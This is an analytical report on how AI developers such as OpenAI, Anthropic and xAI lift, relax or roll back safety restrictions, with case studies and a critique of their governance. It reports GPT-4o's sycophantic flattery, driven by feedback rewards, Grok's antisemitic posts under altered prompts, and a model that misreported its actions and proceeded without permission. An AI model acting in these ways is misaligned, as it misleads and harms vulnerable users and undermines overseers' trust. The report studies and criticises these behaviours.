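# When AI Developers Lift or Roll Back Their Own Safety Restrictions

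## What developers restrict, how restrictions end, and who decides

A safety restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on a model, its users or its own conduct to prevent harm. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have imposed many such limits on themselves and later removed a good number. Some restrictions now fall under legal duties. OpenAI, for instance, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But developers still choose most of their restrictions, and the people who impose a limit can usually lift it.

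Developers undo four kinds of restriction. One is a limit on release, where a company keeps a model private, publishes it in stages, or offers it only to vetted users under a trusted access programme. Another is a filter on requests, where anyone can use the model but the developer blocks certain questions or tasks.

Pauses are rarer. In a pause, the company stops training a model, or stops its own staff from using it, until it has fixed a problem. A pause makes sense only if a model can do harm before its public release. OpenAI now takes that possibility seriously, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) links the speed of development to new monitoring and security measures.

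Finally, developers make written commitments, including usage policies that tell customers what they may do with a model. Withdrawing a commitment doesn't immediately change any model, but it has an effect later, when the company faces a decision that the commitment would have settled. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and no longer promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did.

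### Three ways to undo a restriction

A developer may lift a restriction because the risk proved smaller than it feared, or because it has found a better way to control the risk. Both reasons are factual claims, so outsiders can ask for evidence, such as tests of the model's capabilities, attempts to break its safeguards, and records of misuse.

A developer may also lift a restriction because it turns away people with harmless requests or uses too much computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. It is reasonable to weigh such drawbacks, and a restriction that prevents little harm but has large drawbacks should probably go. But lifting a restriction for these reasons leaves the risk unchanged or raises it, so the company has to argue that the benefits are worth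 the risk, and it can't use figures on user satisfaction to show that the model became safer.

When developers roll back an update, they withdraw a change and return to an earlier version, usually because the change made the model behave worse. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, withdrew changes to its chatbot Grok that July. Unlike lifting a restriction, a rollback normally adds protection, but news coverage tends to describe both as companies "reversing course".

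In practice, decisions to lift restrictions often combine a claim about risk with a complaint about the burden of the restriction, and an early case shows how hard it can be to separate the two.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The restriction therefore had a review date but no exit condition, which is a requirement stated in advance that ends a restriction once it is met.

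OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November 2019. Research partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. When OpenAI released the full model, it cited the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason for doing so. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

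Other findings suggested that releasing the full GPT-2 model was risky. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

The credibility scores support a fairly narrow claim, that the last version added little to what was already public, partly because OpenAI had published the 774-million version three months before. In a staged release, each step makes the next easier to justify if the developer always compares it with the previous step and never with no release at all. Two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, also weakened the case for waiting when they published their own replication of the full model in August. The restriction ended because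 the harm had not shown up, the remaining increment looked small, and withholding the model protected less than it once had. OpenAI chose its research partners and made the decision itself.

### How a filter with a fallback works

Once OpenAI had published GPT-2 for download, nobody could recall it. Developers now run most of their leading models on servers they control, which lets them check each request and adjust the checks later. The usual tool is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags the ones it judges risky. In outline:

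1. A user sends a request, and the classifier gives it a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. If the score falls below a boundary that the developer has set, the main model answers.
3. If the score lies above the boundary, the system refuses, or it hands the request to a less capable model, which answers instead. That handover is the fallback.
4. A classifier can also read the main model's answer while the model is writing it, and stop it partway.

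Anthropic's policy page still includes an October 2024 plan for a very similar system without the fallback (Anthropic, 2026). In that plan, the classifier updates its score with each word fragment the model produces. Slower checks follow, in which an inexpensive model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Anthropic intended to retrain the classifiers regularly on newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

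A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Making the classifier stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a hypothetical example, a classifier receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. At a strict setting, it catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. If the developer loosens the setting, wrongful blocks might fall to 0.1%, or about 1,000, while the classifier catches only 70 of the harmful requests. The change lets through about 9,000 more harmless requests and 20 more harmful ones.

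Even at the strict setting, more than 99% of the flagged requests in this example were harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. A high share of mistaken blocks therefore doesn't prove that a filter is badly made. Whether the looser setting is worthwhile depends on what those 20 requests could lead to. Usable advice on growing a pathogen would be far more serious than insulting poems.

A developer can also retrain the classifier to better separate harmful and harmless requests, which may reduce both kinds of error. Users see fewer refusals whether the classifier has improved or the boundary has been loosened. Distinguishing the two requires both error rates, measured on the same test requests before and after the change. The false negative rate is harder to measure because people generally don't complain when their harmful requests succeed, as they do when harmless ones are refused.

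A fallback makes false positives less disruptive because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a developer can keep a strict boundary for longer. Exemptions for vetted users have a similar effect. For example, a biologist with a verified identity can get past the filter while the boundary stays the same for everyone else.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The largest developers decide whether a model needs such a filter using a safety framework, a set of published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

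OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI both sets this condition for ending the halt and judges whether it has been met.

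People have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, test scores inform what the company calls a holistic judgment, and doubt can be enough to trigger action. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold.

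Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, takes a looser form. It lists thresholds, Anthropic's own plans for each, and stricter measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone. Some of Anthropic's own plans are still quite specific. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it built for this purpose. Under this wording, Anthropic may stop blocking harmless requests but shouldn't make the filter easier to defeat.

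Both frameworks deal with catastrophic harm. OpenAI's threshold is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rules about sexual content, emotional reliance on chatbots or election campaigning are mostly in other documents, so a company can relax them without following the procedures described below.

### Who has the power to decide

At OpenAI, a model covered by the framework first goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a set of company leaders from different departments. The group reviews the test results and planned safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protections. It cannot block anything, and OpenAI says explicitly that it has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes every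 final decision, and may decide without the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership. It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse, but the framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee's consent. The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee sits within the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Many of the foundation's directors also serve on the commercial board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

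These arrangements may soon change. The published framework dates from April 2025, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) also relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters because the quality of the advisory group's advice depends on the assessments it receives.

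Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, together approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

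The Trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. Their main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. Under the same terms, a single share that the seven founders hold through a separate company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share lapses once the number of founders in that company has been below three for 90 days. The Trust can also call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers.

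How well this works as a check is debatable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had found no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Replacing directors is also slow, and the decision it is meant to correct may take effect within hours.

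The companies differ more sharply in how they change the rules themselves. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the company's policy, after consulting the Trust. OpenAI changes its Preparedness Framework through its usual process, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, and the board does not have to vote.

Neither company has a general procedure for lifting a restriction. OpenAI does have a rule for weakening safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and it reviews significant changes in how it deploys a model if they make the earlier safety reports inapplicable. Anthropic undertakes to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report, which may be months after the change. Much therefore depends on the individual case, and on the answers to five questions:

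1. What did the developer restrict: a release, a kind of request, its own training or internal use, or its future conduct?
2. What changed: the model, the safeguards, the estimate of the risk, or only the cost of keeping the restriction?
3. What evidence did the developer give, and did it bear on the risk or on the cost?
4. Who made the decision, and could anyone have stopped it?
5. Who outside the company checked the evidence, and did they do so before the change or after it?

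## Two withdrawn updates: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot became so flattering that people started baiting it for fun. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, describe a user who asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT said it had potential. Ynetnews' *'We messed up'* quotes a more serious exchange, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication to follow a spiritual journey and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

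Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model flatters or agrees with people to win their approval. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce it by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is longer and unusually candid about how the update passed OpenAI's checks. The developer Simon Willison (2025) found the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

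### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains a ChatGPT update in three steps:

1. It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text.
2. It trains that model on example answers that people or other models wrote.
3. It gives the model prompts and scores its answers using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.

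The reward signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and their relative weights shape the finished model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

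The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed the new signal and measured the effect.

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad decision could pass. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

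OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Users liked the candidate, which staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to it daily. But flattery can raise both measures, so OpenAI couldn't tell from these results whether the model was more useful or only more flattering.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had to choose whether to trust the testers' unease or the favourable numbers, and that it launched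 the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase for volunteers before launch.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight.
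- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would better check whether models followed its Model Spec, the document describing how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy test did appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5 in August. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI had also started using a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training.

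OpenAI then added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people showing signs of delusion or mania. In the mental-health test, only 27% of answers from the 15 August version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An October update raised this to 93%. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low first score was likely. Even so, the result shows that a model with a good sycophancy score can still do badly on a closely related danger.

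OpenAI has been less consistent about blocking launches. It released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 even though its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported slightly worse results on emotional reliance and, for one version of the model, on mental health. OpenAI promised to investigate.

A harder case came in August 2026, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages broke OpenAI's policies, up from 3.3% for the June version of the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls this a statistically significant regression. OpenAI launched the update anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would keep monitoring.

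This was much the same conflict as in April 2025, and OpenAI again relied on the live test. In its favour, OpenAI had a relevant test this time and published the bad result, and the new model still did better than the May version of its predecessor. But OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that A/B tests measure such rare harms imprecisely, so a live test that finds no increase is weak reassurance. Its 2025 promise was specifically not to let A/B results override other warning signs.

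OpenAI did block a launch the following month, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model had become worse in two ways. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Deception had been on the list since May 2025, so the cancellation is good evidence that the promise can constrain OpenAI.

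The other promises are harder to check. OpenAI now publishes safety results for some routine ChatGPT updates, which partly fulfils its promise of better communication. But neither the GPT-5.1 addendum nor the August 2026 report has a section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't track the sycophancy score, which the 2025 failure made important. Willison also complained that OpenAI gives very little detail about the contents of its "Production Benchmarks", the main set of difficult test conversations. Outsiders also can't see how much weight OpenAI gives to hands-on testers.

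### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back, and paying users soon had it again. Business Today's *OpenAI adjusts GPT-5 personality after user pushback, restores GPT-4o for paid users* (2025) reported that OpenAI also began changing GPT-5's tone.

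Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports Altman's explanation that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He also said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

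None of these reasons concerned safety. OpenAI began offering GPT-4o again within days of reporting that the model was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement on OpenAI's own test. It hadn't presented the August removal as a safety restriction, so it had no safety finding to withdraw. Still, the removal had moved people to a less sycophantic model, and restoring GPT-4o partly undid that.

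The protests showed that people valued GPT-4o, but OpenAI was also starting to test for strong attachment to a chatbot as a possible harm. Abrupt removal can hurt people too. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, Brandon Estrella, a user in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. A former therapist interviewed for the same article feared that losing the model could lead to suicides. These concerns support withdrawing the model gradually and helping attached users, and they would have justified bringing GPT-4o back for a fixed period. OpenAI set no end date, but Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

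In October 2025, around the time he announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's mental-health limits, Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was harming some users but said that paying adults would keep it for the time being. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so 15 days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still build products on it.

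OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models now had the warmth and creative support that users had asked for, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was small partly because people had to pay and then select the model from a menu, and it could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people. The Wall Street Journal reported a further reason from people briefed on the decision. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. By then, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users.

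If that report is accurate, OpenAI's public explanation left out the reason that mattered most for safety. This matters in practice because a company that cites low usage when it retires a model never has to publish what it learned about the harm.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's withdrawal in July 2025 involved instructions to a chatbot and no retraining. Grok answers people on X, Elon Musk's social network, and Musk had complained that it repeated the views of established media. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI changed Grok's public system prompt. It told Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased, as PolitiFact reported, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

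On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". That day, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and temporarily stopped Grok from replying on X.

Late on Friday, xAI apologised and published a technical explanation, in which it blamed a different change. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July xAI updated software that feeds instructions to Grok. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had tested the effect of individual lines and found three responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it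 to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep the reader engaged by replying as a human would. Together, these made Grok reinforce extremist views already in a conversation.

xAI deleted the old instructions, reworked the system and promised to publish the new prompt. Naming the exact lines was useful, and more specific than OpenAI's account of its reward signals. But xAI released no results from its experiments, and its explanation treats the episode as an accident. Days earlier, it had deliberately added an instruction very similar to one of the three it blamed, and that instruction was live for about two days. The public evidence can't establish how much each change contributed.

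The rollback was also incomplete. The Decoder found that the instructions for Grok 4, xAI's newer model, still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, although xAI had removed this permission from Grok 3. On 15 July xAI published further changes because Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" posts. Willison (2025) highlighted a new instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

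xAI had been through this before. In May 2025 it blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt after Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa, and it restored the previous version, as The Decoder (2025) reported. It also posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That let outsiders see the deliberate change in July, but the old instructions entered through a separate route, so publishing the prompt didn't expose them.

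### Why a rollback needs less evidence than a release

OpenAI withdrew HH, its April GPT-4o update, after a weekend of complaints, and xAI switched Grok off within a day. Both companies acted before they fully understood the cause, and they were right not to wait.

Suppose a harmful update does 10 units of damage a day compared with the old version, while a good update brings 1 unit of benefit. If the chance that the update is harmful is *p*, using it causes 10*p* units of damage on average, and going without it forgoes 1 − *p* units of benefit. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, or about 9%. A developer should therefore release the update only if it is at least 91% confident that the update is harmless, and withdraw it as soon as its confidence falls below that.

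The same threshold applies to releasing a model and rolling it back. A release needs more evidence because the developer has to establish confidence that the risk is acceptable, while a rollback needs only a good reason to doubt that. By this standard, the unease of OpenAI's testers about HH was enough if it raised the chance of serious harm above an acceptable level, even without proof that the model was sycophantic. Favourable A/B results did little to lower that chance because the tests weren't designed to detect sycophancy.

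The calculation assumes that the old version is safe to return to, which was doubtful for GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that staff called GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They say OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

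Returning to GG was still a sensible emergency measure because it was immediately available and less bad than HH. Keeping it was a separate decision and harder to justify. In the example above, if the old version already does 6 units of damage a day, returning to it prevents 10 more but leaves the 6. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt but acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that such changes have less effect than retraining. Neither of its reports on the episode gave a sycophancy score for HH or GG, so the public couldn't tell how much of the problem remained.

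The possible harm was serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't separate the versions of the model, so it can't show how many of these cases GG contributed to. Still, harm this serious is a reason for a developer not to treat a rollback as the end of an incident. After the emergency, the developer should scrutinize the restored version as closely as a new one, test it for the fault that prompted the rollback, and set a deadline for fixing whatever remains.

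This also applies when a company brings back an older model because people miss it. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 should have met the standard for a release, even though it looked like a rollback, because no emergency made speed more important than evidence and OpenAI already had a test on which the old model did worse. Similarly, although a few offensive posts were enough reason to switch Grok off, xAI needed evidence that it had found the cause and that the repair worked before switching it back on. xAI published its explanation of the cause without the test results that would have let others judge the repair.

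## OpenAI's plan to relax mental-health limits and allow adult content

On 14 October 2025, two months after OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would become less cautious. He wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, but had since managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported that OpenAI would also allow erotica for verified adults, probably in December. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that the limits had made ChatGPT less enjoyable and that the next version would behave more like "what people liked about 4o".

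The relaxed limits would affect how ChatGPT talked to everyone, including people in distress. Only adults would have access to erotica, and OpenAI was still building the system to determine which users were adults.

OpenAI's newest safeguards were only weeks old. In early September it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Altman's post included no measurements of how well these changes had worked. OpenAI also hadn't published criteria for lifting the limits, so outsiders couldn't tell how much improvement would count as having "mitigated" the problem.

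The timing made the announcement look worse. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025) pointed out that California's governor had vetoed a bill on companion chatbots for minors less than 24 hours earlier. Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). He also denied that OpenAI was retreating from its mental-health safeguards and called erotica just one example of giving adults more freedom.

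### The figures OpenAI published two weeks later

OpenAI published the evidence on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had written detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation, describing the warning signs and what good and bad answers look like. It used these guides to estimate how many people showed those signs in a given week and how often ChatGPT's answers fell short.

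| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Drop in undesired answers in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Drop in undesired answers as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Share of acceptable answers in automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

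Small shares of ChatGPT's users represent many people because it had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly (2025). For suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week. The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people appear in more than one group, so adding the groups would overstate the total.

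These are rough numbers, and OpenAI warned that they include false positives. If its detection system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives. The system will also miss people who hide their distress. The figures count people who showed signs of a problem while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

The drops in undesired answers are more relevant to Altman's claim, but they are relative to a starting rate that OpenAI didn't publish. A 65% drop would leave 7% of answers in these conversations undesired if the August rate had been 20%, but 0.7% if it had been 2%. OpenAI didn't publish the final rate either, so outsiders can't work out how many undesired answers people were still getting.

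Other AI models graded the automated tests, which used more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. A score of 91% therefore doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide went badly.

Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network also rated more than 1,800 answers and found a clear but smaller improvement. The new model gave about 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in the mental-health conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of ratings, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The comparison with GPT-4o is useful because many users wanted that model's personality back, and Altman was promising something like it.

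Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, though it still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. The same lab had earlier worked with OpenAI on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But the finding is awkward for a company about to add a feature that could deepen people's attachment to its product.

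### Can a company declare a problem solved before publishing a measure of it?

Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, thought the company should have to prove its claim. In a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he described how OpenAI came to ban erotica. In 2021, the product safety team discovered that a customer's role-playing game, built on OpenAI's models, was producing a lot of sexual content, some of it involving children. By one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. Adler worried most about how attached people became to the chatbots and what volatile sexual conversations might do to users who were already struggling.

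Adler saw little evidence that OpenAI had solved this. The October figures were a small step, but they included no earlier data for comparison, so they didn't show whether things were improving. Adler wanted regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, like the safety reports that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish.

He was right about the shares of users. A single week's estimate can't show a trend, and OpenAI warned that its future measurements might not be comparable with these. The criticism is less fair to the figures on ChatGPT's answers, because there OpenAI compared the new model with older ones.

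That comparison somewhat exaggerates progress. OpenAI created the automated tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis or mania after it released the August model, then ran them on that version. It built the tests around its existing models' failures. Every model has its own weak spots, so if the questions target the old model's, a new model that is no better overall will tend to score higher.

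OpenAI's older self-harm tests are a useful comparison because they were already in use in August. Failures fell by a little under half on both, from 12.6% to 6.7% on the test of how ChatGPT responds to people who express an intention to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11% on requests for self-harm instructions. On the new tests, failures fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. This gap is a reason to put more weight on the older tests and the clinicians' ratings, although OpenAI may have made the most progress where its model had been worst, since that was the point of the update.

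It would be unreasonable to require a developer to have a test ready for every harm before anyone has noticed it, because the developer could then never lift a restriction it had imposed in response to an unexpected harm. Running the old model on a new test is a sensible substitute, and OpenAI did that. But it shouldn't have announced its conclusion 13 days before publishing the results. Critics had no figures to examine when OpenAI made its promise, and by the time it published the results, it had that public promise to defend.

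The October results are good evidence that the safeguards helped, but they came from a model with those safeguards in place. Altman wanted to relax some of the limits, and better tests of the same model wouldn't have shown whether that was safe. OpenAI needed to test the relaxed version. An improvement under restrictions can even be a reason to keep them. The closest thing to a test of relaxed limits was GPT-5.1's slightly worse result on emotional reliance that November.

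OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to Adler directly, though publishing such results for new models partly meets Adler's request for regular reporting.

### Age checks and the advice against adult mode

In May 2024, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could allow adult content "in age-appropriate contexts", Michigan Public (2024) reported. By October 2025, it had made a working age check the condition for going ahead. OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 if it couldn't confidently confirm their age, and that adults could prove their age to unlock more.

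OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, now expected it in the first quarter of 2026, once OpenAI had improved its age prediction, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. On 20 January OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. Adults misclassified as minors could submit a selfie to an identity-checking company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026).

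This was a weaker condition than the one Altman had announced when he promised erotica to "verified adults", because predicting that someone is an adult does not verify it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI could lower that number by requiring more certainty before treating someone as an adult, but it would then have to ask many more adults for a selfie. It never published an error rate that it would consider acceptable.

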